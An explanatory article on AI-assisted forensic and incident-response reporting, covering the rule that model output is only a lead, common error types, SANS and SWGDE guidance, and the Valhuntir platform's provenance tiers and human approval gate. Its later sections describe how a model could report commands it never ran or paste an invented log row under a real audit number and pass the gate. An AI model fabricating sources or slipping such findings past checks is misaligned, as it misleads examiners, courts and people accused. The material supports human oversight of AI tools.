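# Rules for AI-assisted forensic and incident-response reports: treating model output as a lead, not as evidence

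## Leads, evidence and artifacts in a forensic report

Digital forensics is the recovery and study of data from computers, phones, servers and networks to establish what happened on them. Police laboratories do this work on seized devices. Incident-response teams do it for organizations after a break-in or data theft, usually while still trying to get the attacker out. Digital forensics and incident response share most of their methods and are together abbreviated DFIR. Both produce a written report that sets out what the examiner did with the data, what the data show and what the examiner concludes from them.

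Many examiners now use large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. According to Magnet Forensics' *Why human validation matters*, 68% of DFIR professionals in a 2026 industry survey used AI in their investigations, up from 20% two years earlier. Magnet sells forensic software and has an interest in the trend, but nobody in the field seems to dispute that AI use is growing. The adoption of these models brought a rule that anything a model produces is only a lead. A conclusion may enter the report only after a person has traced it to recorded data and checked that the data support it.

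### Who reads the report, and what a wrong sentence costs

In a criminal case, the readers of a forensic report are investigators, lawyers, a judge and perhaps a jury. After an intrusion into a company's systems, they are the company's executives, insurer and regulators, and a court may read it later. The *Guide to Integrating Forensic Techniques into Incident Response*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes what such readers need: full detail and perhaps copies of the data for the police, network traffic for a system administrator, and a short overview for senior management. In *AI can help in DFIR, but it cannot replace investigator judgement* (2026), Joseph Williams, an incident responder at the security firm Pen Test Partners, lists four questions that clients ask: how the intruder got in, which systems or data they reached, whether the intrusion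 is still going on, and what the client should do now.

Few of these people can read raw logs. The Scientific Working Group on Digital Evidence (SWGDE), a body of practitioners that issues guidance to forensic laboratories, therefore requires results that a layperson can understand (*Requirements for Report Writing in Digital and Multimedia Forensics*). The layperson depends on the report's wording and has no independent way to notice that it is wrong.

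An error in a forensic report can get the wrong person arrested or fired. A company that has exposed protected data may have a legal duty to notify agencies and the people affected, so a report that wrongly clears a server can leave those people unwarned. An insurer may pay or deny a claim because the report gives the wrong date for the attacker's entry. Courts can also reject the work. The law-firm article *AI Takes the Stand* cites *In re Celsius Network LLC* as an example of courts excluding AI-generated evidence when experts fail to verify the output or explain the method.

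Such errors predate language models. SWGDE's *Establishing Confidence in Digital and Multimedia Evidence Forensic Results* describes a faulty tool that reads a web browser's history and attaches the count for one search to the entry beside it. The examiner reports that someone searched 75 times for "how to murder your wife", when the person searched for that once and for "history of Rome" 75 times.

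### From acquisition to signature

NIST divides forensic work into collection, examination, analysis and reporting. During collection, the team copies the data before studying it. A tool then computes a hash, a short value derived from all the data, for both the original and the copy. Matching hashes show that the copy is faithful. The team also keeps a chain of custody, a log of who held the evidence, what they did with it and when. The team does the later work on the copy, so the original stays untouched.

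During examination, examiners extract the data relevant to the request by searching for names and patterns, sorting files by type and recovering deleted material. In NIST's example, one day's firewall log might hold millions of records, of which five relate to the event. During analysis, examiners interpret what they extracted, and they may decide that no conclusion is yet possible. SWGDE's *Best Practices for Computer Forensic Examinations* asks for findings that the data support and that another examiner can replicate. It also tells examiners to note the source of each artifact of interest as they work. Without those notes, nobody can later trace a statement in the report to its source.

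A forensic report states the request, the items examined, the process and the results, and gives the basis for any opinion. Where an event has two plausible explanations, NIST says the analyst should consider both and try to prove or disprove each. A second examiner may review the draft. A named person then authorizes and signs the report, and any later correction requires a new report that identifies and explains the changes. The signature gives a court someone to question. The trade site Police1 remarks that when AI is used in this work, the investigator testifies, not the technology.

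Language models are now used at several of these stages. In examination, they help investigators search for evidence. *Scout* (2025), a research framework for finding digital evidence quickly, builds on earlier proposals to use ChatGPT to analyze logs and write search patterns and scripts. In analysis, they assemble timelines, translate messages and suggest connections between devices, uses that the forensic software company Cellebrite covers in its advice to investigators. Security teams have begun to try them for the initial sorting of alerts, although Blackard (2026) says in *From Alert to Evidence* that their usefulness there is still uncertain. Models can also draft reports. In *Evidence-Grounded LLM-Assisted Android Mobile Forensic Reporting*, Das, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) had three models write complete reports on phone data.

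It matters where model output enters an examination. A list of search hits is clearly a set of places to look, and the examiner has to open them to learn anything. That check is easier to skip when the model drafts a paragraph, which already reads like a finished result and can be signed without opening any of the source material.

### What a log row shows

Suppose that a company's remote-access server holds a row with the time 02:14, the account name jmorris, the network address 203.0.113.25 and the result "login accepted". The row is an artifact, a piece of recorded data that an examiner can open and show to others. Files, database records and registry keys (settings that Windows stores) are artifacts too. SWGDE's *Digital & Multimedia Evidence Glossary* (2016) ties the word to the use of a device: data that such use creates and that show past activity. The terminology standard ASTM's *E2916-19*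 (2019) is broader and includes by-products of a purely technical process, a useful reminder that computers write many records with nobody at the keyboard. (In image analysis the same word means a flaw, such as the blocky patches in a compressed photograph.)

Evidence is an artifact, with its documented origin and handling, offered to support a conclusion. NIST points out that lawyers strictly reserve the term for items a judge has admitted, but it adopts the common, looser use. A lead is a statement that gives an investigator somewhere to look but proves nothing by itself. "Check the jmorris account" is a lead, whether it comes from a colleague, an anonymous caller or a language model. A finding is a statement of fact or interpretation proposed for the report.

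The row supports only the finding that the server accepted a login to the account jmorris from that address at 02:14 by the server's own clock. It does not show that Jane Morris logged in. Somebody may have stolen her password, she may have lent it to a colleague, or a scheduled program may have used it. The address belongs to a connection, which a whole office may share. In NIST's example, a network sensor links an event to a machine, the machine's audit log links it to a user account, and a further log indicates what the user of that account did, but these records still don't identify the person using the account. Investigators call that remaining step "placing the suspect behind the keyboard", and Williams warns that an investigation can rarely rely on a single artifact. A door-badge record, or a private message sent from the same machine in the same minutes, might help connect a person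 to the login.

A finding is traceable if a reader can follow it back, step by step, to the artifact it came from, and supported if that artifact, correctly read, justifies it. "Jane Morris logged in at 02:14" is traceable because the examiner can point to the row, but the row does not support it. Das and colleagues make the same distinction for AI-written reports, and say that neither a trail to an artifact nor fluent prose establishes by itself that a statement is supported.

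### Four ways for a draft to be wrong

A model that drafts a paragraph about this login can make four different errors.

| Error | The draft | The logs |
|---|---|---|
| Invented fact | "The account logged in again at 02:31." | No such row exists. |
| Misread artifact | "The login came in the middle of the night." | The server's clock runs on universal time; in the company's Singapore office it was 10:14 in the morning. |
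| Conclusion stronger than its artifact | "Jane Morris logged in." | The row names an account and an address. |
| Omission | No sentence at all. | At 01:58 the help desk reset the password of jmorris after a phone call. |

A model's errors are usually called hallucinations, meaning output that states as fact something its source material contradicts or does not contain. The term covers the first two rows of the table and, read broadly, the third. It does not cover omissions, so a model that never hallucinated could still produce a misleading report.

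SWGDE's similar list of errors for ordinary forensic tools covers incompleteness, inaccuracy (which includes reporting artifacts that do not exist and joining unrelated items) and misinterpretation. It has no separate category for overstrong conclusions, probably because conventional tools extract records and leave people to draw the conclusions. According to SWGDE, a software bug nearly always gives the same wrong result for the same input, so a laboratory can find it by testing and document it, whereas a language model can give different answers to the same question. The podcast Digital Forensics Now (2025), drawing on the experience of the examiner Stacey Eldridge, warned that AI output in forensic tools can be dangerously inconsistent.

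Suppose the laboratory requires a source for every sentence. The invented login at 02:31 should fail at once, because there is no row to cite, and a simple program can check whether a cited row exists. The requirement is weaker when the model cites a real row for an invented event, because only a person or program that compares the row's content with the sentence will catch the error.

Misreadings more easily survive a demand that each statement link to its source record. Williams gave a model event logs from a training exercise, which he chose because they easily lead to wrong conclusions. An attacker had created an account called servicemgmt and given it administrator rights, but the model described it as a built-in or insignificant service account. That statement could have linked correctly to the log and still been false. To catch the error, the reader needs to open the record, know what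 its fields mean and look at the events around it. Catching an overstrong conclusion takes another skill, because an examiner who reads every field correctly must still ask what else could have produced the same record.

*10 Best Practices For AI-Assisted Investigations*, a Forensic Focus guide, says that tracing every conclusion to its supporting evidence removes "a category of risk entirely". That is defensible for invented facts, if somebody follows the links to the evidence. For misreadings and overstated conclusions, the links only make it possible to check the report against the evidence.

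Requiring a source for every statement doesn't catch omissions, because an omitted fact leaves no statement to check. Every statement in the draft about jmorris could be true and sourced even if the draft left out the password reset, which may point to an impostor on the phone. SWGDE gives a hypothetical example in which a laboratory deletes 100 files from a disk to test a new tool for recovering the names of deleted files. The tool lists 75 names, all of them genuine. A reviewer who checked every name would find no mistake, but 25 files would still be missing. The laboratory learns of them only because it made the disk itself, and it concludes that nobody may use the tool to claim a complete list.

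In a real case, nobody has a complete list of the relevant evidence to check the report against. To find omissions, an examiner has to search the data independently of the model's output and compare the results with the report. Cellebrite warns its customers that AI tools answer only what people ask, and that gaps in the data supplied become gaps in the results. The risk of omission is greatest for material that favors the suspect, because a question about proof of guilt may not turn it up.

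### The rule and the checks around it

Cellebrite states the rule in its now-usual form. Every AI-generated finding should link to a specific artifact in the original evidence, a qualified practitioner must independently verify every finding that anyone intends to rely on, and the examiner must document each step. The link guards against invented findings, and careful verification guards against misread or overstated evidence. Some teams build the rule into an approval gate, so that a finding enters the report only after it meets stated conditions and a named person accepts it.

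The idea of a lead is much older than AI. Detectives treat an anonymous call or an informant's story as a reason to look for proof, and intelligence services commonly grade a source's reliability separately from the credibility of what it reports. Similarly, SWGDE treats a forensic tool's automatic report as supporting documentation and makes the examiner responsible for the examination report. Casey, Jones and colleagues (2026), five practitioners who led a session at the digital forensics conference DFRWS, apply the same reasoning to AI models. They support using AI to generate leads, sort documents and help with code, but not to decide whether an image depicts a child. They hold that the examiner cannot delegate the duty to evaluate and validate results. SANS, a cybersecurity training organization, also insists on human accountability in two frameworks it has published for AI in this work.

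An examiner verifies a particular result by checking it against the artifact or by using a second method, for example by opening the 02:14 row or reading the same log with another tool. A laboratory validates a tool or method in advance by trying it on data with known answers, as in the deleted-file test. SWGDE concedes that no amount of testing can prove a tool correct in every use. Testing is even less conclusive for a model whose answers vary, so verification matters more. SANS says its own experimental AI-assisted forensic project, Protocol SIFT, has not been formally validated for use in forensic cases.

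Later, before the report is released, a second qualified examiner does a technical review of its findings and the underlying records. SWGDE's *Glossary of Terms* includes notes and data in this review as well as conclusions. A colleague who reads only the finished text will miss a log that the first examiner misread.

All of these checks depend on people doing them carefully, so they are vulnerable to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough checking. Experiments have measured this bias in other settings. In a forensic office, an examiner might open the cited row, see the right account name and move on without checking how the clock was set.

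The hosts of Digital Forensics Now argue that proper verification leaves no reduction in examination time, so examiners must choose between trusting model output to save time and checking it. Cellebrite reports that agencies using tools like its own cut initial triage time by more than 80%. Both claims can be true because triage is only the first sorting, and verification comes after it. Cellebrite's figure doesn't show how much time is still saved once an examiner has checked every lead that reaches the report.

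## Laboratory rules and review checklists: SWGDE and the SANS frameworks

Forensic laboratories had rules for checking reports long before examiners could draft them with language models, and most of the binding rules are still these older ones. The bodies that regulate and accredit laboratories have written little about generative AI (models that produce text, images or code on request), and most of the advice on it comes from practitioners and software companies.

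### What laboratories required before AI

In its 2018 requirements for reports, SWGDE tells examiners to list every item they received, whether or not they examined it, and to disclose any departure from the laboratory's standard procedures. If a subcontractor supplied part of the analysis, the report must identify that part. This rule may not cover language models. If an outside company's model summarized 40,000 messages, a laboratory could plausibly call the model a tool and mention it only in a list of software, even though it would have to disclose the same work by a human contractor.

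Accreditation rules, rather than SWGDE's requirements, cover the examiner's working notes. Accredited laboratories work to ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for the competence of testing laboratories, which requires them to review and authorize results before release. The US accreditation body ANAB adds requirements for forensic laboratories in AR 3125. According to ANSI's *What Is AR 3125*, every forensic laboratory that ANAB accredits must meet them. SWGDE cites one clause, which requires technical records to be detailed enough for another qualified reviewer to evaluate what the examiner did and interpret the data. A reviewer cannot do this if the examiner pastes a chatbot's answer into the report and keeps neither the question nor the messages behind the answer.

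NIST's *Technical Reviewer* entry in a lexicon of forensic terms defines the reviewer as the person who determines whether the examiner performed the appropriate examinations and whether the reported results agree with the recorded data. The wording comes from a standard for firearms laboratories, but it suits digital work too. Asking which examinations were appropriate is one of the few ways to discover an omission. For the suspicious login to the jmorris account, a reviewer who asks which records the examiner should have searched may think of the help desk's password resets, even if they are not in the draft.

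Technical review forms can record little detail. The toxicology form in the Alabama Department of Forensic Sciences' *Supervisor/Manager Independent Technical/Administrative Review Checklist* (2024) has one box for "Reported findings confirmed" and another for correct and complete methods. A tick doesn't show which records the reviewer opened. That may be enough for a case with a few charts, but the software vendor Cellebrite estimates that an average smartphone extraction contains hundreds of thousands of artifacts, and a tick doesn't show whether the reviewer looked at the ones that matter.

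### What regulators have written about generative AI

SWGDE appears to have issued no document specifically on generative AI. Its *Published* page lists more than a hundred final documents, the newest from July 2026, and the only title that mentions artificial intelligence is a 2021 overview of trends in video analysis. The *Drafts Released For Comment* page had no such title in November 2025. The *Positions and Considerations* page has none either, although SWGDE has taken positions on facial recognition and hash algorithms. An examiner who uses a language model therefore has to rely on SWGDE's general documents.

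The Forensic Science Regulator for England and Wales has statutory powers. *Using AI in forensic science* (Pugh, 2024), by the Regulator at the time, explains that the Regulator must publish a code of practice, which courts can admit in evidence. The second version of the code, *Forensic science activities* (Forensic Science Regulator, 2025), took effect in October 2025. Specific expectations for language models are still under discussion. According to *Digital Forensics Specialist Group Minutes 15 May 2026* (OFSR, 2026), published by the Regulator's office, the Regulator may obtain short-term funding for a project on AI and the code. The specialist group that advises him admitted that it has limited knowledge of how police digital units already use these tools.

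The specialists did agree that structured uses, such as sorting images into categories, would likely be easier to assess than open questions about a case. A laboratory can count how often a classifier miscategorizes known images, but a question such as "what was this person planning?" has no fixed set of right answers. They also considered a clear audit trail essential, including prompts, outputs and the steps of each decision, so that the defense and the court can examine how the police used the tool. These views are recorded in minutes, and a laboratory cannot fail an inspection for ignoring them.

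The same group had met in February with a newly appointed Regulator. According to OFSR's *Digital Forensics Specialist Group Minutes 2 February 2026* (2026), he questioned whether automatic transcription is reliable enough for witness statements, and a member warned that companies were offering police large volumes of new technology without sufficient testing. To have a new code in 2027, the group would need to develop its changes by the end of 2026.

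Guidance elsewhere tends to be general. Stacey, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *A Responsible Artificial Intelligence Framework for Forensic Science*, reviewed existing AI policies for New Zealand's forensic institute. They found that the policies share principles but lack the detail an organization needs to apply them, so they wrote their own framework. The Academy of Experts, in *Guidance for Expert Witnesses on the use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), asks experts to consider carefully how their use of AI affects their duties, which is sensible but gives a reviewer nothing specific to check.

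### The two SANS frameworks

SANS, the training organization, has tried to give examiners more specific directions. Forensic Focus' *Digital Forensics Round-Up, September 02 2026* (2026) reported the release of two frameworks, DF+AI for digital forensics and IR+AI for incident response. Both are for trained examiners and analysts, and match uses of AI to the phases of an investigation and the risks in each. SANS aligned DF+AI with SWGDE's practices and IR+AI with the Cybersecurity Framework 2.0, NIST's general scheme for managing security risk.

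Heather Barnhart, who heads the forensics curriculum at SANS, led the work and explained the ratings in Digital Forensics Now's *The AI Investigative Framework Interview with Heather Barnhart* (2026). She first put "AI never" or "AI optional" in every box, until colleagues told her that this was insane and that examiners would fall behind. Barnhart worked for Cellebrite for almost seven years and still consults for it, but she doesn't use AI in her own forensic investigations. She refuses to call the frameworks best practices. The ratings reflect what experienced examiners think is safe, and she cited no measurements of how often models fail in each phase.

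DF+AI has six phases. Barnhart rated triage "AI recommended" and validation "AI never", and described how much AI use is allowed in the others.

| Phase | Place of AI | Reason or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Identification | It may point to further sources that appear in data the examiner already holds, such as a USB drive or an online storage account. | It should not imagine devices that no record mentions, and the examiner may lack legal authority to search what it suggests. |
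| Collection and preservation | Conventional automation, such as hash checks, continues. Only an organization with trained staff should consider a language model for similar tasks. | AI should not go and collect evidence by itself. |
| Triage | "AI recommended" | It can help an examiner who doesn't know where to start. |
| Examination and analysis | It may assist, but a person must validate every conclusion. | Barnhart wanted "AI never". Her co-authors objected that some laboratories treat triage as part of this phase. |
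| Validation | "AI never" | Tools can misconstrue data, and a mistake can cost someone a job or a victim justice. |
| Reporting | The examiner documents what AI contributed. | In Barnhart's view, nobody could even try to reproduce an output without the prompt that produced it. |

Barnhart also applies "AI never" to attribution, the step that ties a person to an act. A model may recommend a line of inquiry but not conclude that somebody did or did not commit the crime. Her example is the murder of four students in Idaho. The data she describes contained no connection to the victims and no useful locations, so a model might have cleared the man responsible.

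The podcast's hosts asked why triage didn't have a more cautious rating, since a wrong choice of focus can affect the whole case. Barnhart replied that the rating is only "recommended", and that a model helps only if the relevant data exist and an experienced person knows what to ask. She also shared a rule of thumb she had read and adopted: don't use AI for any decision that can't be undone. This is a better guide than the name of a phase, because some triage decisions can't be undone. In one of her examples, a quick scan of 40 laptops in a lounge could show which one somebody had used to visit a prohibited website. If the investigators take only that laptop, the owners of the other 39 may erase them before anyone discovers a mistake, whereas a laboratory that already holds all 40 can search the rest later.

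The British specialists' minutes also distinguish screening devices at a scene from screening them after seizure. OFSR records that no police force holds accreditation for screening at scenes, and that some officers use triage tools outside accredited laboratories, often without consistent standards or training. So SANS recommends AI for a phase in which British police have weak controls. SANS designed the framework for trained examiners, who may not be the people using the tool at the scene.

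IR+AI is more permissive. Barnhart called its early version "lighter and friendlier" and compared responders to a fire crew and forensic examiners to the investigator who later asks how the fire began. The Cybersecurity Framework 2.0 sorts security work into six functions: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. A responder may reasonably disconnect a server based on a lead and reconnect it an hour later if the lead was wrong, but a statement in the final report that the attacker used that server needs the same proof as any other finding.

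### What the model did to the data

An examiner who knows that AI is acceptable in triage still doesn't know what to check afterward. Sleuth Kit Labs, which sells the investigation software Cyber Triage and develops the forensic tool Autopsy, addresses this in *SANS vs SKL DFIR AI Frameworks*. The company lists nine things that software does with data: collect, parse, normalize, enrich, score, display, query, answer questions in a chat, and validate. It considers this scheme compatible with the SANS one and more useful for deciding what to validate. So far, the company has presented the scheme in webinars and blog posts but hasn't documented it in full.

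The jmorris login shows how the checks differ. If a model parsed the server's log, converting the original file into readable rows, the examiner should compare some rows with the raw data and make sure that none are missing. If it normalized a row by labeling it a "user login", the examiner has to know what that server records as a login. If it enriched the row by adding that the network address belongs to a hosting company, the examiner should check who held the address on that date. And if it scored rows by relevance, the examiner should check the low-scoring rows as well as the high-scoring ones, because the model may have given the password reset a low score.

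Parsing errors need particular attention because every later step depends on the parsed data. Sleuth Kit Labs describes a challenge entry in which AI incorrectly decoded an unfamiliar drone data format. The company got a correct result after giving Anthropic's model Claude more data. An examiner who checked the report against the decoded table would have found a matching row and could still have repeated the error.

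### What the vendors promise

Software companies now state the lead rule in their own marketing. Magnet Forensics' *AI in enterprise DFIR* (2026) describes a feature that answers plain-language questions about collected data and links its answers to artifacts. Magnet says the feature "generates leads — not conclusions" and expects investigators to check each finding against its source before they rely on it. Magnet also says an investigation team should be ready to explain which tasks used AI, which models and controls applied, how the team validated the outputs, and what data the model processed. In its survey, teams that hadn't adopted AI cited concerns including legal exposure and the validity of results.

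Cellebrite advises its customers to try a tool first on cases they have already worked by hand. It also advises them to find out whether the model uses the internet as well as the evidence, and to have a qualified human translator verify any translation that enters the record. Sleuth Kit Labs' first AI connection could read case data but not change it, and a later version of Cyber Triage marks AI-generated entries with "[AI]".

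SANS says that in Protocol SIFT, its experimental project, conventional forensic programs remain the only source of analytical output and the investigator always validates, interprets and reports. Barnhart told Digital Forensics Now that she had pressed her own organization on which versions of those programs it uses and who validates them and their output. When the hosts asked whether anyone can validate a language model as a tool, given its random element, she said she didn't know.

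### The review checklist

Together these documents give a reviewer seven checks to make before an AI-assisted report leaves the laboratory.

| Check | What the reviewer does | Who asks for it |
|---|---|---|
| Source opened | Opens the artifact behind each finding and compares it with the sentence | Cellebrite and Magnet Forensics; also part of technical review as NIST defines it |
| Meaning of the field confirmed | Establishes what the system writes in that field, if necessary by recreating the record on a test device | Barnhart, on Digital Forensics Now |
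| Second method or tool | Confirms the result independently with approved methods | Cellebrite; Barnhart, where an examiner doesn't recognize an artifact |
| Alternative explanation | Considers what else could have left the same record and tries to rule it out | NIST's guide to forensics in incident response |
| Gaps stated | Looks for items nobody examined, data the model could not see and departures from procedure | SWGDE for items and departures; Cellebrite for the model's data |
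| AI use recorded | Finds the prompt, output, tool version and resulting decision in the case file | OFSR's specialists; Cellebrite |
| Named signatory | Confirms who authorized the report | SWGDE |

The checks are not equally binding. SWGDE uses "must" for the signature and the disclosure of departures, and it includes the list of items in its minimum requirements. Specialists, a vendor and the trade press advise keeping a record of AI use, and a strict auditor could demand one under AR 3125's clause on technical records. Software can partly automate the first check by rejecting any finding that cites no source.

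Confirming what a field means is harder, and Barnhart gave an example from a recent arson investigation. A note on a woman's phone contained her children's obituary, and its creation date was eight months before the fire, which suggested that she had planned their deaths. Barnhart made a test note and concluded that the date shows when a note was started, not what it said that day. The woman's note could have started as a grocery list. Someone had changed it later, and the investigators copied the phone too long afterward to recover the earlier versions.

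Two commercial tools displayed the note's text beside its creation date. An examiner could have opened the source, confirmed the result with a second tool, and still believed that the obituary was eight months older than the fire. A second tool can catch a fault in the first, but it doesn't help when both correctly display a field that the reader misunderstands. Barnhart makes the same objection to asking several language models for a consensus. She has seen three vendors' tools show the same value because it was in the data, even though it didn't mean what it seemed to mean. Recreating the record on a test device exposed the error and produced the alternative explanation.

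Barnhart's method has a precedent in *Six Steps To Successful Mobile Validation* (Mahalik, Hyde and colleagues, 2021), in which 16 specialists, including staff of competing vendors, set out how examiners should extract, validate and report data from phones. She wants the AI frameworks to develop in the same way, with examiners adding cases where AI worked and where it failed.

Opinions differ on how much of the AI record to keep. Barnhart would require laboratories to record the tool's version and the prompt that led to a reported result, but would let each laboratory decide whether to keep failed attempts. She once worked for a laboratory that avoided tracking examiners' actions because opposing lawyers might use their mistakes to make the firm look incompetent. Forensic Focus' *Managing GenAI Risk In Police Investigations* is stricter and recommends saving prompts, drafts and outputs with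 times, case numbers and user names, along with the human edits to an AI draft. The stricter rule is safer in criminal cases. A search warrant may limit what police can look for, and one of the podcast's hosts pointed out that the defense should be able to obtain questions outside those limits through discovery. Keeping only the successful prompts would hide such questions from the defense.

### Disputes over the rules

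Some examiners told Heather Barnhart that "AI never" has no place in the frameworks. Her husband works at Cellebrite and, by her account, argued with her constantly about AI. Jared Barnhart writes in a trade-press article, *How to Get Comfortable with AI in Digital Forensics*, that digital evidence has grown faster than the resources to handle it and that using AI "isn't really optional". Heather Barnhart accepts that she may one day be proven wrong, but she would take her name off a framework that let AI perform validation.

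Much of this dispute depends on what "validation" includes. A model that searches a draft for contradictions, or suggests innocent explanations for a login, gives the examiner more leads to follow. Using it becomes dangerous when its approval replaces the examiner's. Sleuth Kit Labs lists "validate" among the operations it is assessing for AI, so the two schemes are less consistent here than the company suggests. "Never" is a reasonable rule for deciding that a finding is correct, but it would be needlessly strict if it also stopped an examiner from using a model to look for mistakes.

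Technical review needs a second qualified examiner, which a one-person laboratory does not have. Barnhart called such a laboratory a nightmare even without AI, because the examiner is a single point of failure. She personally advises using AI for routine office tasks to free time for forensic work, and the hosts suggested keeping it out of casework until the examiner has a colleague to consult. A neighboring agency could provide the review, though the arrangement would take up both agencies' time. Small agencies are under pressure to process phones quickly, and Barnhart has heard of laboratories whose managers ordered them to use AI because they had received funding for it. Accredited laboratories have some defense against this, because the standard's text in the State of Connecticut's *Internal Audit ISO 17025 and AR 3125 Criteria* forbids them to let commercial, financial or other pressures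 compromise their impartiality.

Brandon Epstein, a former detective who works for Magnet Forensics, makes a broader objection in *We're holding AI to a standard to which we've never held humans*. He argues that nobody has tested how completely human examiners find the relevant data, and that two examiners with the same data would not return identical results. Courts still trust examiners after fairly general questions about their training, he says, while critics ask for a model's source code and training data. Police1 has published a similar argument, that AI-assisted review should be compared with human review under real working conditions.

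That comparison is the right one, and Epstein is right that a human examiner does not guarantee a complete search. But laboratories do hold examiners to standards. Technical review exists because examiners make mistakes, and SWGDE has had guidelines for proficiency tests since 2015. Epstein also thinks measuring human error in the field is unfeasible, yet he proposes measuring AI error rates on known datasets. A laboratory could test his claim directly by giving its examiners the same datasets and comparing the results.

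There are also reasons to treat examiners and models differently. A lawyer can ask an examiner in court why she read a record as she did, and her reputation depends on the answer. Casey and colleagues argue that she should not leave it to a lawyer or judge to decide whether a model's output is reliable. Pugh warned that quality failures in forensic science can do the most harm when a system fails rather than an individual. An examiner who misunderstands creation dates affects her own cases, but a widely used model that makes the same error could repeat it in every laboratory that installs it.

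## Valhuntir: software that rejects findings without a source

A busy examiner can forget steps in a review checklist, such as opening a source or noting which tool produced a result. Valhuntir, a platform for AI-assisted incident response, enforces part of the checklist in software. It rejects any finding that has no stated source, keeping it out of the case file. Findings that it accepts remain drafts until a person approves them with a password, and only approved findings go into the report.

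SANS uses Valhuntir in the labs of FOR508, its advanced incident response course, and lists it under Steve Anson, who co-wrote the course. The software and its documentation are published under the name AppliedIR. AppliedIR's *Releases* dates the first version to 28 February 2026. Version 0.6.1, released on 16 April, added a display that lets an examiner trace a finding back through the tool run to the evidence file. A workshop from the same course takes place in Melbourne on 15 October 2026. According to Lemon's *Hands-on Agentic AI for digital forensics and incident response* (2026), participants will direct an AI agent, a model that plans steps and runs tools itself, through a simulated break-in, then edit, approve or reject what it proposes.

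### From evidence file to proposed finding

The examiner supplies the language model, for example Anthropic's Claude. Valhuntir connects it to forensic software through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that lets a model call outside programs. The model can call up to 100 functions this way, according to AppliedIR's *Valhuntir Platform Documentation*. Conventional programs read the disks and logs. The model decides which program to run, reads the output and proposes what it means.

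The examiner first registers each evidence file or asks the model to do it. Valhuntir computes the file's hash and stores it in a register for the case. According to AppliedIR's *User Guide*, no finding can refer to an unregistered file. The examiner can recompute the hashes at any time to check that no file has changed since registration. That check cannot show whether the file was a faithful copy of the seized device. AppliedIR's *Security Model* leaves this to procedures outside the platform, such as the chain of custody and the use of write blockers, devices that stop a computer from altering a disk while reading it. It also tells examiners to load only working copies, and only data they are willing to send to their AI provider.

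Valhuntir writes a log entry each time the model runs a tool through it. According to AppliedIR's *Architecture*, the entry records the tool and its settings, the time, the examiner, the case, a summary of the result and a unique audit number. The number sift-steve-20260124-042, for example, gives the component that ran the tool, the examiner, the date and the position in the sequence. If a lawyer asks a year later where a sentence in the report came from, the examiner can give the exact command.

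Most tool output does not become a finding. If a program reads a file and returns 42 entries, that fact goes in the log. AppliedIR reserves findings for what belongs in the final report, such as a suspicious artifact, a causal link between events, or evidence that rules something out. A significant gap in the evidence also counts as a finding, so the examiner can record what nobody could check.

Before submitting a finding, the model should show the examiner the actual log row or record, not a summary, and wait for the examiner to agree in the conversation. AppliedIR's *MCP Reference* also puts submission after the examiner's agreement. AppliedIR calls this the intended flow, but none of the checks it lists confirms that the conversation took place.

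The model submits each finding as a form with separate fields for what it found in the data (the observation) and what that might mean (the interpretation). It must also choose a confidence level (high, medium, low or speculative), justify that choice and give the audit numbers of the tool runs the finding is based on. It should attach the artifacts, each with its source file, the command that processed the file and the raw output.

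Separate fields for observation and interpretation are a good defense against overstated conclusions. For the 02:14 login, the observation would be that the server accepted a login to the account jmorris. Any claim that Jane Morris herself logged in would have to go under interpretation, where a reviewer can question it. The model can still put an inference in the observation field, since software cannot easily tell the two apart.

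### The four provenance tiers

When the model submits a finding, Valhuntir searches its logs for the audit numbers and assigns the finding to one of four provenance tiers, based on its recorded origin.

| Tier | Where the record of the tool run is | AppliedIR's description | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP | In the log of the Valhuntir component that handled the run | System-witnessed, the highest level of trust | Stored as a draft |
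| HOOK | In a separate log of the commands that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has run | Framework-witnessed | Stored as a draft |
| SHELL | In no log, but the finding lists the commands | Self-reported | Stored as a draft |
| NONE | Nowhere, and the finding lists no commands | No evidence trail | Refused |

The tiers differ in how the tool run is recorded. In the MCP tier, the platform writes the log entry, so the model cannot fabricate a run that never happened. In the HOOK tier, a small script records each command Claude Code executes. In the SHELL tier, the only record is a list of commands submitted with the finding, and a hallucinating model could include a command that nobody ran.

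Valhuntir rejects findings that state no source, but it accepts those whose source it cannot confirm and labels them as self-reported. This compromise is reasonable because examiners sometimes run programs outside the platform, and anyone who doubts a listed command can rerun it. A stricter laboratory could tell its examiners to reject every SHELL finding until someone repeats the work through a logged tool.

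Each artifact attached to a finding must also have an audit number that exists in the logs and a source file listed in the evidence register. These two checks would reject the invented login at 02:31 if the model made up an audit number for it.

The gate could still accept an invented log row attributed to a real source. Suppose the model cites the real audit number of the run that read the server's log, names the registered log file, and pastes in a row for 02:31 that the log does not contain. AppliedIR also says that the software checks for "sufficient evidence", but it does not define the phrase or describe any comparison between the pasted row and the tool's real output. An examiner could expose the false row by repeating the logged command. Citations that don't match their sources are a known weakness of AI-written reports, so it would be valuable for the gate to compare pasted rows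 with the tool's output.

### Why the grounding score is only advisory

Valhuntir also gives each finding a grounding score, which measures whether the investigation consulted reference material. One source is a searchable library of more than 22,000 records about attack techniques, detection rules and forensic artifacts. Another is a database of 2.6 million records of files and processes that are normal on Windows. The third is OpenCTI, a system that holds intelligence about known attackers and their tools.

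A finding scores STRONG if the investigation used at least two of these sources. It scores PARTIAL if the investigation used one, or if the finding traces to a registered evidence file. Otherwise it scores WEAK. The software includes the score in its response to the submission. This may prompt the model to look something up, but even a WEAK finding can become a draft.

AppliedIR allows such findings because they may be valid. For example, a statement that a server accepted a login at 02:14 rests on the server's log, and a library of attack techniques would add no support. The references also have gaps. The Windows database returns UNKNOWN for most non-Microsoft software, and AppliedIR warns that this result is neutral and does not indicate an attack.

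A mandatory score would also be easy to meet. As AppliedIR describes it, the software checks the logs for whether the model used the reference sources, not whether the answers supported the finding, so a model could get a STRONG score with two pointless lookups. A hurried examiner could mistake STRONG for a judgment on the evidence, when it only counts the sources the model consulted.

### Approval and the report

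Valhuntir stores every accepted finding as a draft. The examiner reviews the drafts in the Examiner Portal, a browser page that shows each finding with the chain from evidence file to tool to output. The examiner can edit the text, change the confidence level, approve the finding or reject it. AppliedIR's *CLI Reference* describes the same operations on the command line, where the examiner can attach a note to an approval, replace the model's interpretation before approval, and give a reason for a rejection.

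Approvals take effect only after the examiner enters a password. The model has no function for approving anything and does not have the password. Valhuntir uses the password to compute a signature over the observation and the interpretation. If someone later changes either text without the password, the signature no longer matches.

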